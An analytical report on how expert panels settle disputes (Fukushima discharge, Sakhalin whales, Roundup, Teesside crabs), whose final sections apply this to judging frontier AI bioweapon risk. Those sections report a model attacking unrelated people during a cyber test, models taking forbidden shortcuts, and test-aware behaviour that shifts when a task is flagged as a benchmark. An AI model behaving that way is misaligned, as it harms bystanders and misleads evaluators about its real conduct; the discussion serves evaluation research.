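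They had even less information about deliberate attacks. NIH kept its full threat assessment secret and published only an overview, which the National Research Council found "frustrating to read" because it had no conclusions. The residents could not read the full assessment, but Saris read it in private. According to the ruling, one method rated Boston the most attractive of the three sites to terrorists because of its population and the site's proximity to it. The assessment also ranked people working inside the laboratory as a greater threat than outsiders. It nevertheless concluded that the risk would be essentially the same at all three sites if the laboratory adopted the extra security measures it proposed. Saris asked for evidence that the laboratory was adopting them and received it, partly under seal.

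NIH argued that no attack could do more harm than the earthquake, which would already release everything in the building. This argument is reasonable for a bomb but does not cover theft. The assessment describes a terrorist taking a pathogen out of the laboratory and spraying it in a crowded place with a nebuliser and fans, but gives no estimate of the consequences on the grounds that it would be too speculative. The FBI had concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, so theft by an insider was plausible. The risk of theft may not be a good reason to choose one site over another, since a thief can travel, but it is relevant to whether the laboratory should exist at all.

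The residents had questioned that too, arguing that the country had built many similar laboratories since 2002 and that newer research methods needed live pathogens less often. Saris left this judgment to NIH, which was carrying out instructions from Congress. The residents also pointed out that the university had sold the suburban site in 2008 and that the Boston building was already standing. NIH could still have refused to fund level 4 work there, but it was now comparing a finished laboratory with two hypothetical ones.

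State judge Janet Sanders removed the last legal obstacle in 2014, according to Boston University's *NEIDL takes two steps toward full operation*. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention approved level 4 research in December 2016, and the Boston Public Health Commission gave final permission a year later. By then the laboratory had collected more than 50 permits and approvals, and the building had stood mostly empty since 2008, according to The Boston Globe's *Research On the World's Deadliest Microbes will soon begin at a Boston Lab* (2017). The commission required the university to give it and the city council at least 30 days' notice of each new level 4 project.

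### Two panels on the Fukushima water

Both expert groups in Boston advised on the same assessment, but in the dispute over Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, two panels worked for conveners with opposing interests. An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the plant in 2011, and by 2023 its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had filled more than 1,000 tanks with about 1.3 million cubic metres of contaminated water. TEPCO can filter out most of the radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen that becomes part of the water. It planned to dilute the treated water with seawater until it contained less than 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre (the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water is 10,000) and release it into the Pacific over several decades.

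Japan chose this plan in April 2021 and asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review it. The IAEA's task force consisted of agency staff and 11 outside experts, including some from China, South Korea and the Marshall Islands. Its job was to judge whether the plan met the IAEA's safety standards. The task force visited the plant. IAEA laboratories and others in several countries tested water samples to check TEPCO's measurements.

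In July 2023 the IAEA reported that the plan was consistent with its standards and that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. TEPCO had estimated that the most exposed local people would receive at most about 0.03 microsieverts of radiation a year, compared with roughly 2,000 from natural sources. The IAEA stressed that it was not recommending the policy, which was Japan's decision.

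In 2022, the Pacific Islands Forum, a group of 18 countries and territories, appointed a panel of five scientists to give it independent advice on Japan's plan. People in many of these places remember the nuclear weapons tests that other countries carried out in the region. The panel could question TEPCO and study its data but, unlike the IAEA, had no laboratory programme.

They concluded that there was too little information to call the discharge safe, and recommended postponing it. TEPCO had sampled only a minority of the tanks, and had usually tested for only a few of the 64 radioactive substances on its list. The scientists also worried about substances building up in seabed sediment and marine life. They wanted Japan to take alternatives more seriously, such as using the water to make concrete, or storing it in stronger tanks while the tritium decayed. (Half of any quantity of tritium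 disappears in about 12 years.)

Japan replied that TEPCO would mix and test each batch of water before releasing it, and would refilter any batch that failed. This is a good answer to the complaint about the tanks if the tests cover the right substances, because untested water cannot harm the ocean while it stays in a tank.

It does not address the panel's complaint about alternatives. Arjun Makhijani, one of the five scientists, argued that the IAEA had neglected its own guidance, which says that an activity's benefits should outweigh its harms, and that neighbouring countries would bear some of the risk without any benefit. The IAEA held that justifying the plan was Japan's responsibility. The task force did not set out to rebut the Forum's panel, and much of what the two groups wrote is compatible, because a discharge can meet every safety standard and still be a worse choice than waiting.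 The task force had no mandate to compare the options, while the Forum's scientists were advising governments that would gain nothing from the discharge and had good reason to ask about alternatives.

The discharge began in August 2023. By March 2025 TEPCO had released 11 batches, a total of about 86,000 cubic metres. The IAEA, which keeps staff at the plant, reported that the tritium in each batch was far below the limit of 1,500 becquerels per litre. TEPCO's readings in the sea near the outlet sometimes reached tens of becquerels per litre, and it must stop the discharge if they reach 700. These results support TEPCO's predictions about dilution and answer some doubts about whether it could control what it released. They show less about sediment and marine life, where any build-up could take many years to appear.

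## What follows a finding: remedies, binding force and acceptance

The scientists who advised the Pacific Islands Forum recommended postponing the Fukushima discharge, but Japan began it the following year. A finding changes what happens only if somebody has to act on it. More severe remedies usually require more leverage.

The mildest remedy is information. To publish the finding, a convener needs only the right to do so, which it can secure before the panel starts. A product warning is harder to obtain, because the manufacturer has to print it and a regulator may have to approve the wording.

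Monitoring people's health or the environment takes years, and someone has to keep paying for it after public interest in the dispute has faded, so a promise to pay is rarely enough. DuPont paid for medical tests in the Ohio Valley because a court-approved settlement required it to.

Panels seldom award compensation themselves. The pressure to pay it usually comes from the threat of a trial. A panel's findings make a lawsuit stronger or weaker, and the two sides adjust their settlement offers accordingly.

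A company's managers have to make any changes to operating conditions, such as rerouting a pipe, limiting noise or handling a substance differently. They may do so to keep a licence, a loan or a good reputation. Cambridge could fine or close laboratories that broke its rules on genetic research.

Suspension is usually the remedy operators resist most. Cambridge's council used its public health powers to obtain a three-month pause from Harvard, and a judge ordered Falmouth to shut down its wind turbines. An expert panel that wanted an AI developer to stop training a model would likewise need a government or court with legal power over that developer.

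### The Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel

In 2004 Sakhalin Energy, a company then owned by Shell, Mitsui and Mitsubishi, was considering building an oil platform near the summer feeding grounds of a critically endangered group of gray whales, and running a pipeline through those grounds. It needed loans from public and private banks. Campaigners organised petitions and took an inflatable whale to bank headquarters in London and Switzerland. The banks began to worry that lending would breach their own environmental guidelines, according to IUCN's *Independent Evaluation of the Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel*, which outside evaluators carried out in 2018.

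At Sakhalin Energy's request, IUCN convened a first panel of scientists that year. On the panel's advice, the company moved the pipeline away from the gray whales' feeding grounds at considerable expense. In a closing statement, *Western Gray Whale Advisory Panel*, three members of the later panel call this move perhaps the most tangible achievement of the whole process (Reeves, Donovan and Weller, 2022).

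The lenders then wrote a permanent panel into the loan agreement. Sakhalin Energy had to fund it, submit any change in its whale protection plans for review, and carry out "all reasonable recommendations" that Russian law allowed. If the company refused one, it had to explain why, and IUCN published the explanation. The panel had 8 to 12 scientists at a time. It began work in October 2006 and held 22 formal meetings over the next 15 years.

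The panel spent much of its effort on seismic surveys, in which ships send loud, low-frequency sound into the sea floor to look for oil and gas. The noise can injure a whale at close range, so the crew must stop when one enters an "exclusion zone" around the source. A wider zone protects the individual whale better, but it also interrupts the survey more often. These delays can push the survey later into the season, when it disturbs more whales because more have arrived to feed. For a survey in 2018, panel members and company staff agreed on a zone of one kilometre, and the Russian regulators accepted it. This was half the distance the regulators had imposed in 2015, so someone unaware of the trade-off might have thought the panel was favouring the company.

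By 2018, the panel and its predecessors had made 595 recommendations, 453 of them to Sakhalin Energy. The evaluators list 302 of the 595 as carried out satisfactorily and 27 as open. Another 104 were refused or became irrelevant before being carried out properly. The evaluators do not give the outcome of the other 162, so the share carried out satisfactorily was between 51% and 78%. They also warn against relying on such counts, because refusing one major recommendation can do more harm than following several minor ones does good.

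In 2015 Sakhalin Energy rejected a major piece of the panel's advice. It and a neighbouring operator, Exxon Neftegas, both planned seismic surveys in the feeding area that summer. The panel had worked on Sakhalin Energy's survey for more than a year before it learned of Exxon's, and Sakhalin Energy was late in supplying information about its own plans. In May the panel publicly advised Sakhalin Energy to wait until 2016, but the company went ahead. The two operators agreed not to survey at the same time, but this pushed Sakhalin Energy's work later into the season, when more whales were present, and meant surveying at night.

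Three years later, a Russian ministry refused a permit for the underwater microphones that would have measured how much noise reached the whales. The panel considered the microphones essential, but Sakhalin Energy carried out the survey without them, taking some extra precautions. The evaluators found that the lenders had rarely, if ever, acted as referees in such disputes, although many of the people involved saw them that way.

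### The company that stayed outside

Exxon Neftegas developed its own project off Sakhalin at about the same time. It did not need public finance, and Russian law did not require it to join the panel, so it stayed out. IUCN's evaluators compared the two companies to see what difference the panel had made.

On many issues the companies' practices looked similar, but the evaluators found two important differences. In 2015 Exxon Neftegas used an exclusion zone of only 500 metres, compared with Sakhalin Energy's two kilometres. In 2016 Exxon Neftegas did construction work in a lagoon beside the feeding area without submitting its whale protection plan for independent review. The panel issued a statement of "extreme concern", and the company did not formally respond.

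The exclusion zones are weaker evidence than they seem. Russian regulators imposed the two-kilometre zone, and Sakhalin Energy would have used a recommended zone of one kilometre if allowed. The right distance also depends on how powerful the equipment is. On the other hand, one person told the evaluators that Exxon Neftegas had based its 2015 precautions on those Sakhalin Energy developed with the panel's help in 2010. If so, the panel improved both companies' behaviour, and comparing them understates its effect. The clearest difference is that outsiders could check Sakhalin Energy's claims about its precautions but not Exxon Neftegas's.

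The panel could also do little about a danger if the company responsible had stayed outside the process. From 2005, its members and their predecessors asked for more research on the whales' food supply, which they thought might depend on nutrients from the lagoon. Sakhalin Energy replied that it did not operate in the lagoon. Exxon Neftegas did operate there, but it rejected the theory and would not support independent research to test it.

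### Independence, data and the end of the panel

The evaluators asked people involved with the panel to rate how objective it was and how independent of Sakhalin Energy, IUCN, the lenders and the Russian authorities. The average score was 8.7 out of 10. Only 46 of the 125 people invited took part, and 24 of those had reasons to think well of the arrangement because they were panel members, IUCN staff, or Sakhalin Energy staff or consultants. Campaign groups gave some of the highest scores, which is more persuasive than the average.

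The same groups rated the information the panel received at only 5.67. Much of the data came from a research programme that the two oil companies ran together, and Sakhalin Energy needed Exxon Neftegas's consent to share it. Panel members sometimes received conclusions without the data behind them, or received data too late. For example, they got the 2016 underwater noise recordings one day before their November 2017 meeting. Even entirely independent members could therefore be unable to check what the companies told them.

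Funding was another weak point. Sakhalin Energy agreed the panel's budget with IUCN, and neither the members nor the lenders regularly reviewed it. The budget rose until 2010 and had fallen back to its 2006 level by 2018. The company gave the evaluators detailed figures for its spending on whales, but withdrew permission to publish them after reading the draft.

The panel closed at the end of March 2022, when IUCN's contract with Sakhalin Energy expired. Russia had invaded Ukraine a month earlier, but most of those who discussed the matter with the evaluators had already expected the company to stop paying for the panel once it repaid its loans, which it planned to do by 2021. When asked whether the company would keep up its best practices after 2021, panel members gave an average score of 3.83 out of 10.

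Reeves and colleagues report that the number of whales feeding off Sakhalin and south-eastern Kamchatka grew by about 5% a year between 1995 and 2020, to between 220 and 270, excluding new calves. This growth began well before the panel existed, and nobody knows how fast it would have been without the panel or without the oil industry. The panel may have helped the project go ahead, since the banks might have refused to lend without it. The evaluators accept that not drilling would have been safer for the whales, but they think another operator would probably have drilled there eventually, with less outside scrutiny.

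### Roundup: a panel that would bind people

Sakhalin Energy could refuse its panel's advice and explain why afterwards. In the United States, the German company Bayer proposed a much stronger panel, one whose finding could end people's legal claims.

In 2018 Bayer bought Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup. Many users had sued, saying its active ingredient, glyphosate, had given them non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. IARC had classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it unlikely to cause cancer when people use it as directed.

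In June 2020 lawyers asked a federal court in California to approve a settlement covering future claims against Bayer over its glyphosate weedkiller, Roundup. The *Motion for preliminary approval of settlement* (2020) proposed a compensation fund, money for research and a science panel whose members the two sides would choose together. If the panel found that glyphosate does not cause cancer, the people covered could make no more claims against Bayer, according to the trade magazine CHEManager (2020). If it found that Roundup does cause cancer, their cases could proceed.

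The panel would have decided "general causation", meaning whether Roundup can cause cancer and at what dose. The judge, Vince Chhabria, doubted that judges and juries could lawfully hand this question to scientists, even with both sides' consent, and could not see how this would help the people covered by the proposal (Chhabria, 2020). The lawyers withdrew it.

They returned in February 2021 with a $2 billion settlement and a weaker panel. Its seven members would give an opinion on whether Roundup can cause the lymphoma, and anyone covered who later sued would have to let the jury hear it, though jurors could disagree. Those covered would also give up punitive damages, which courts award to punish a company rather than to compensate for a loss. In return, they would get about four years of medical monitoring and access to a compensation fund, which would probably pay $10,000 to $60,000 to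 those who fell ill.

Cabraser, Lieff and colleagues (2021), in *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Proposed Class Settlement*, argued that people who were not ill gave up relatively little, because they could still turn down the fund's money and sue for compensation. A temporary halt to lawsuits would hardly affect those who had neither sued nor hired a lawyer. Trials are slow, costly and uncertain. The lawyers added at the hearing that many plaintiffs were already waiting for a trial, and that a jury 15 years later was unlikely to award more in punitive damages than in compensation.

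The panel itself also has a good argument in its favor. Whether Roundup can cause this cancer has the same answer in every case, yet each new jury had to consider the question afresh, hearing from experts paid by the two sides. A jointly chosen panel would have given all the juries the same evidence, from scientists who worked for neither side.

Judge Chhabria refused the settlement in May 2021. *Pretrial Order No. 235* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021) concentrated on people who had used Roundup but were not ill. Experts for both sides had testified that the lymphoma can take 10 or 15 years to appear, and the judge understood that doctors generally cannot detect it before symptoms appear. Both the monitoring and the fund could therefore end before many of these people fell ill. They would still have lost their right to punitive damages, without knowing how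 Monsanto would behave in the meantime, and Bayer could then offer them less to settle.

The order says that the science panel does not seem so great a concession "on the surface", provided that the inquiry is fair. But Monsanto had lost the "battle of the experts" in three trials, and the plaintiffs had a strong advantage on causation. An unfavourable opinion endorsed by the court could greatly reduce their chances of winning and lower the value of any settlement. This worry was realistic, since the judge who appointed the breast implant panel said it had lowered settlement values in the 1990s.

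Chhabria's objection to the panel concerned bargaining power, not whether Roundup causes lymphoma. If it does not, the plaintiffs' advantage was a mistake that a good panel might have corrected. But a judge reviewing such a settlement has to ask whether people would get a fair return for what they gave up, and this group would have given up a strong position for very little.

Their advantage ended in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that federal pesticide law bars claims in state courts over the lack of a cancer warning on Roundup's label, as reported in CBS News' *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto in case over cancer risks* (2026). Chhabria had suggested in 2021 that a label could tell users that IARC and the EPA disagreed. Anyone who wants even this mild remedy must now persuade the company and federal regulators. In October a Missouri jury sided with Bayer in a case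 that rested on other grounds, including design defects.

A Missouri judge approved a new nationwide settlement on 20 November 2026. Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over as long as 21 years (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*). Average payments range from $10,000 for people diagnosed at 78 or older to $165,000 for heavily exposed workers who develop an aggressive form of the disease before the age of 60. The long duration largely answers Chhabria's complaint about the four-year fund. But Gerson Smoger, a lawyer who opposed the deal, objected that it binds future patients for decades, with no chance of punitive damages, while the product stays on sale. The decision can still be appealed. Bayer continues to deny that Roundup causes cancer, so hundreds of thousands of people may have their claims settled while the scientific question remains open.

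### When a panel takes away a right

The whale panel took no legal rights from anyone, so campaigners who disliked its advice could still lobby the banks or go to court. The Roundup panel proposed in 2020 would have given a final answer to a question that people could otherwise have put to a jury. The 2021 version would have let them go to trial but probably made it harder for them to win.

Giving up the right to sue can be fair. Residents of the Ohio Valley accepted that they could not sue over diseases the C8 Science Panel did not link to PFOA. They lived in a few known water districts, so they could find out whether they had drunk contaminated water. They gave up a much less certain advantage than the Roundup plaintiffs would have given up, and they received substantial benefits in return, whatever the panel found.

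Roundup users were scattered across the country, and many were healthy and might not have known of any risk. The 2021 settlement would have covered them unless they opted out. Chhabria thought healthy users would probably ignore the proposed advertisement because it was unclear and promised money to people who already had cancer. Treating their silence as consent would have been hard to justify.

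A finding may also stay binding after the evidence for it weakens. Eight years after the C8 panel finished, its members had become less sure of their finding on thyroid disease. If a Roundup panel had cleared glyphosate and a large study had later contradicted it, people who fell ill afterwards would have needed a way to reopen the question. A settlement could provide one, for example by letting a court recall the panel when important new research appears, but the company would then get less of the certainty it was paying for.

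### The dead crabs of Teesside

A panel without binding force has to persuade people. A British government panel tried to do so in 2023 but had little success with its critics.

In October 2021, large numbers of dead and dying crabs and lobsters, some twitching unusually, began washing up on the coast of north-east England, eventually along at least 70 kilometres of it. Defra, the government's environment department, led an investigation that suggested an algal bloom was the likely cause. Local fishing communities brought in researchers from Newcastle, Durham and York universities after the Environment Agency found pyridine, a toxic industrial chemical, in the dead animals, according to Chemistry World. The researchers, led by the marine biologist Gary Caldwell, concluded that dredging had released the pyridine from the sediment of the River Tees. The dispute became a national political issue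 because some people blamed dredging carried out for the Teesside freeport, one of the government's main development projects, according to *University scientists criticise conclusion that new pathogen was most likely cause* in Research Professional News.

A parliamentary committee asked for an independent review in October 2022. Defra's chief scientific adviser, Gideon Henderson, set up a panel with 12 other specialists and chaired it. The full panel met three times between December 2022 and January 2023 and relied on existing data. Its remit covered every possible cause of the deaths but excluded food safety, the economic consequences and the government's handling of the investigation.

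Defra's *Independent Expert Assessment of Unusual Crustacean Mortality in the North-east of England* (2023) gives each possible cause a rating from a scale that climate scientists use:

| Possible cause | Rating | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A disease or parasite new to UK waters | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Toxins from an algal bloom | Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Lack of oxygen after an algal bloom | Unlikely | Under 33% |
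| Pyridine from industry or sediment | Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Another toxic pollutant, or chemicals in run-off | Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Toxic chemicals released by routine dredging | Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Dredging to create new or deeper channels | Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

The panel ranked disease first because it could explain why the animals died for so long and over such a wide area, why they twitched, and why most of them were crustaceans. Scientists had found no significant pathogen in the crabs, but they had not done full molecular screening. An algal bloom probably occurred that September, but it would normally have killed a wider range of animals, and it probably ended in early October, while the crabs kept dying.

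The evidence for ruling out pyridine was much stronger than the evidence for disease. Pyridine kills crabs at about 10 milligrams per litre. Neither the Environment Agency nor York University had detected any in the seawater, and even a model that assumed a huge release from the Tees gave concentrations well below the lethal level. Nobody dug new channels in the area between December 2020 and September 2022, so digging for the freeport could hardly have caused deaths in 2021. The "exceptionally unlikely" rating applies only to the period between those dates, although more crabs washed up in the autumn of 2022.

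Caldwell objected that the panel had favoured a disease for which there was no direct evidence, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent panel*. Newcastle University's *Loss of marine life off the North East and Yorkshire coast* (2023) also disputed the conclusion. The criticism is fair. The panel called disease the most likely cause, but on its own scale the chance of another cause could have been two in three. A longer review could have commissioned the missing screening if anyone still had suitable tissue. But doubts about the disease do not make pyridine more plausible unless somebody can find a large enough source of it.

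### Why people accept a finding

Researchers who study scientific advice often distinguish between its credibility, relevance and legitimacy. Advice is credible if people trust the evidence and the experts, and relevant if it answers the question they need answered, in time to be useful. It is legitimate if they think the process treated them and their views fairly. A panel can do well on one of these and badly on another.

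The Teesside panel had well-qualified members and explained its reasoning for each possible cause, so it had a good claim to credibility on pyridine, though less on disease. Its work had limited relevance to fishing crews who had lost their catch. They might well have wanted to know whether officials had investigated properly and what the die-off would cost them, but the panel's charge excluded both questions. The panel also concluded that dredging was probably not the cause but was unsure what was, which left the crews with nobody to claim compensation from and nothing to fix.

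The panel's greatest weakness was probably its legitimacy. One of the two main theories in dispute was Defra's own, yet Defra convened the panel, Defra's chief scientific adviser chaired it and the adviser's office produced the report. None of the 13 members came from the three universities that had helped the fishing communities. The local MP Alex Cunningham called for a "fully independent and entirely transparent" investigation, according to The Independent's *‘Exceptionally unlikely’ crab deaths caused by freeport dredging, report says*.

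The panel had shown some independence by rating Defra's algal bloom theory unlikely. This did not win over the critics, and Cunningham used the finding as further evidence against the government. People usually cannot see how panel members reason in private, so they judge independence largely by who appointed the members and who attended the meetings.

The French and Sakhalin panels handled this better. At La Hague, campaigners took part in the calculations, and although they would not endorse the conclusion, they broadly approved of the method. On Sakhalin, campaign groups attended the whale panel's meetings as observers and raised problems there, which IUCN's evaluators credit with turning outside critics into participants. Defra could have let the fishing communities nominate one or two members. It could also have asked Caldwell's team and Defra's own scientists to agree in advance which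 measurements would distinguish poisoning from disease. This would have taken longer than two months, and the panel might have lost some credibility if the nominees had behaved as advocates.

It is hard to tell how much such changes would have helped, because people who dislike a result tend to find fault with the process too. A better test of a panel is whether anyone accepts a finding that goes against them, as Cambridge's mayor did when the city's review board let genetic research proceed. There was little sign of this on Teesside. The environment secretary, Thérèse Coffey, emphasised that the panel had found pollution and freeport dredging very unlikely to be the cause. The British Ports Association's *BPA Welcomes Independent Report into NE England 2021 Crustacean Die-Off* (2023) welcomed the finding on dredging. Cunningham was happy to accept what the panel said about algae.

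## What a panel would have to judge about a frontier AI model

A panel could answer a specific question about an AI model, such as "With its present safeguards, could this model give people with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon?" It could not usefully answer "Is this AI model dangerous?", just as it could not say whether a factory is bad for a town. A dangerous capability is a hazard, but the size of the risk depends on who uses the model and what safeguards it has. The panel would therefore have to judge what the model can do, how much that would help people with basic training, and whether the safeguards would stop them.

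### Kinds of evidence

The quickest way to gather evidence is to give the model a set of difficult questions, for example about laboratory technique, and compare its score with that of human experts. This can take only hours, but a high score doesn't show that a user could put the model's knowledge into practice. Similar questions may also have appeared in the model's training data.

In agent tasks, testers give the model software tools and a job with many steps. Unlike a question set, these tasks show whether the model can stay on track through a long piece of work.

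Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people. Researchers give it to some volunteers but not others, and compare how well they do on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. The developer Anthropic ran such a trial on virology protocols for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's tests, reports an average score of 0.27 out of 1 for the control group and 0.68 for people using the model as an agent. People helped by Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures each, so their work was still far from sound.

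Testers also need a threat model, an account of how an attack could happen. Specialists list the steps an attacker would have to complete and identify the hardest ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers then test whether a model removes these "bottlenecks". If the model removes none, they may conclude the risk is low.

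This conclusion is only as reliable as the specialists' list. The worst case in the first Boston study, for example, left out contagious diseases. A panel reviewing an AI model should check the threat model before spending much time on the scores.

### From test result to claimed risk in biology

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its abilities and safeguards. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in 2026, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

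A model that refuses dangerous requests will score badly on tests of dangerous abilities, even if it has those abilities. Anthropic therefore ran many of the tests on an earlier version without the usual restraints, although that version also refused occasionally.

| Biology test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 is "notable" |
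| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Experts averaged 0.22 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade suppliers' safety screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 targets | 10 of 10 by one method is "low concern" |
| Experts' rating of the model's help | Median of 2 out of 4 | 4 is a world-leading expert |

These results do not all deserve the same weight. Anthropic doubts that the DNA test predicts real success, because its scoring can reject workable designs and pass useless ones. The company plans to drop the test. The experts' rating of 2 means that the model saves a specialist meaningful time, a more modest result than the question set suggests, where the model scored more than twice as high as the experts.

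Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold. It applied the corresponding safeguards without trying to settle whether the model had crossed it. These include filters that check conversations as they happen, controls on who can bypass them, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, the company judged the risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

The claim of low risk therefore rests mainly on the safeguards, and a panel that examined only the test scores would miss most of the argument. Safeguards are not always on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the company's August 2026 risk report, that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months.

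For CB-2, Anthropic had to judge Mythos 5.1's ability, and decided that it fell short. The model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgment, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. For instance, testers found that some of its figures were guesses and that it played down practical obstacles until challenged. Novices would be less likely to notice these mistakes, so they may gain less from the model than its scores suggest.

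Another exercise suggested the opposite. Five teams, each combining biologists with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than teams of general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had it, so nobody could check this.

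The verdict also depends on a few people. Two chemistry experts thought Mythos 5.1 was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive human evaluations. A panel could recruit its own raters and see whether they agree.

These decisions have become closer calls. In June 2026 Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It launched Fable 5, the version for general use, with almost all biology queries blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

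The results for Mythos 5.2 in November were higher again. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent model. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these figures and agrees that the model does not cross CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision.

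A panel would need to choose its threshold before seeing the data. The Ohio Valley settlement defined "probable link" before anyone knew which diseases would meet the definition. If an AI panel chooses its threshold afterwards, people on the losing side will reasonably suspect that it was chosen to fit the result.

### What a run of failures can show

Suppose testers set a model a dangerous task 100 times and it fails every time. It may still have some small probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt. The probability of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 100 times, and the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 5%:

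(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If the true success rate were above 3%, the testers would probably have seen at least one success. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit when the number of attempts is large. But a 3% rate would mean about 300 successes in 10,000 attempts.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Successes this allows in 10,000 attempts |
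|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | About 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 3 |

An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, testers who make 100 attempts have a 37% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 500 has a better than 99% chance of at least one. This matters most in hacking, where the attacker can see at once which attempt worked. In biology, somebody would have to make and test each design, so a model that is right 1% of the time is much less useful.

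The calculation also assumes 100 genuine, independent attempts at the same task. If the model refuses 80 times, only 20 attempts have tested its ability, and the upper limit rises to 14%. If the testers instead try ten tasks ten times each, they learn little about any other task.

Above all, the limit holds only for elicitation no stronger than the testers' own. Other people might write better instructions, supply better tools or train the model further, and succeed 20% of the time with a model that never succeeded in the original test. Another 10,000 attempts with the original set-up would not reveal this. The Frontier Model Forum lists proper elicitation among the conditions for a valid assessment, but nobody can prove that testers found the best method. A panel could ask a second team to try independently, with enough time and an incentive to succeed. A single genuine success would show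 that the model has the ability, but not how often it succeeds.

### How AI differs from chemicals and laboratories

The C8 Science Panel could study people who had drunk PFOA, but nobody can study a comparable population harmed by AI-assisted biological weapons. The nearest evidence from real use is the misuse that developers detect. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unnamed people had tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to the news station WDBO. Such records show that the threat is real, but they leave out anyone who escaped detection. A panel would therefore rely mainly on trials with volunteers and on threat models, much as the Boston assessment relied on animal experiments and expert opinion.

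PFOA also stayed the same chemical throughout the seven years that the panel studied it. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026, had replaced it with 5.1 by the autumn, and released 5.2 on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A panel that took a year would be reporting on a model that few people still used. A finding that the model could help someone make a weapon would probably also apply to more capable successors, but a finding that it could not might no longer hold after the next release.

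Secrecy was a problem in Boston too, where residents could not read the full assessment of deliberate attacks. AI developers want to protect commercial information, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in redacted form. But even a panel independent of the developers would hesitate to publish its hardest biology questions with the model's best answers. The material could help an attacker, and developers could spoil the test by training later models on the questions. The Nord-Cotentin group's rule that members kept nothing confidential would not work here. Panel members would have to read some evidence in private and tell the public how far their conclusion depends on it.

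The work would be easier in one important way, because testers can experiment cheaply on the model itself. The C8 panel had to reconstruct how much contaminated water people had drunk decades earlier. AI testers can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, change one sentence in its instructions, and see what difference it makes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did something similar after Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task during one of AISI's cyber tests in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently attacked there too. Nobody could rerun the Teesside crab deaths, but where a developer and its critics disagree about why a model failed a task, they could agree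 on an experiment and perhaps have the result within days, if outside reviewers had enough access to run it. Trials with human volunteers would still take much longer.

### A subject that may notice the test

A chemical has the same effects whether or not anyone is measuring them, but a product that can detect a test may pass it and then behave differently in use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers designed the cars to do this, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

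A model may notice that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so noticing does not by itself invalidate the result. A panel would need to know how often noticing a test changes what the model does.

Anthropic's investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated tests, and an AI judge decided whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a panel would not know how to correct the test results.

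A small experiment on Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, suggests that the effect can be large. On a task designed to elicit cheating, the model took a forbidden shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes it as very tentative. The experiment used only one kind of task, but a panel could easily repeat it on many.

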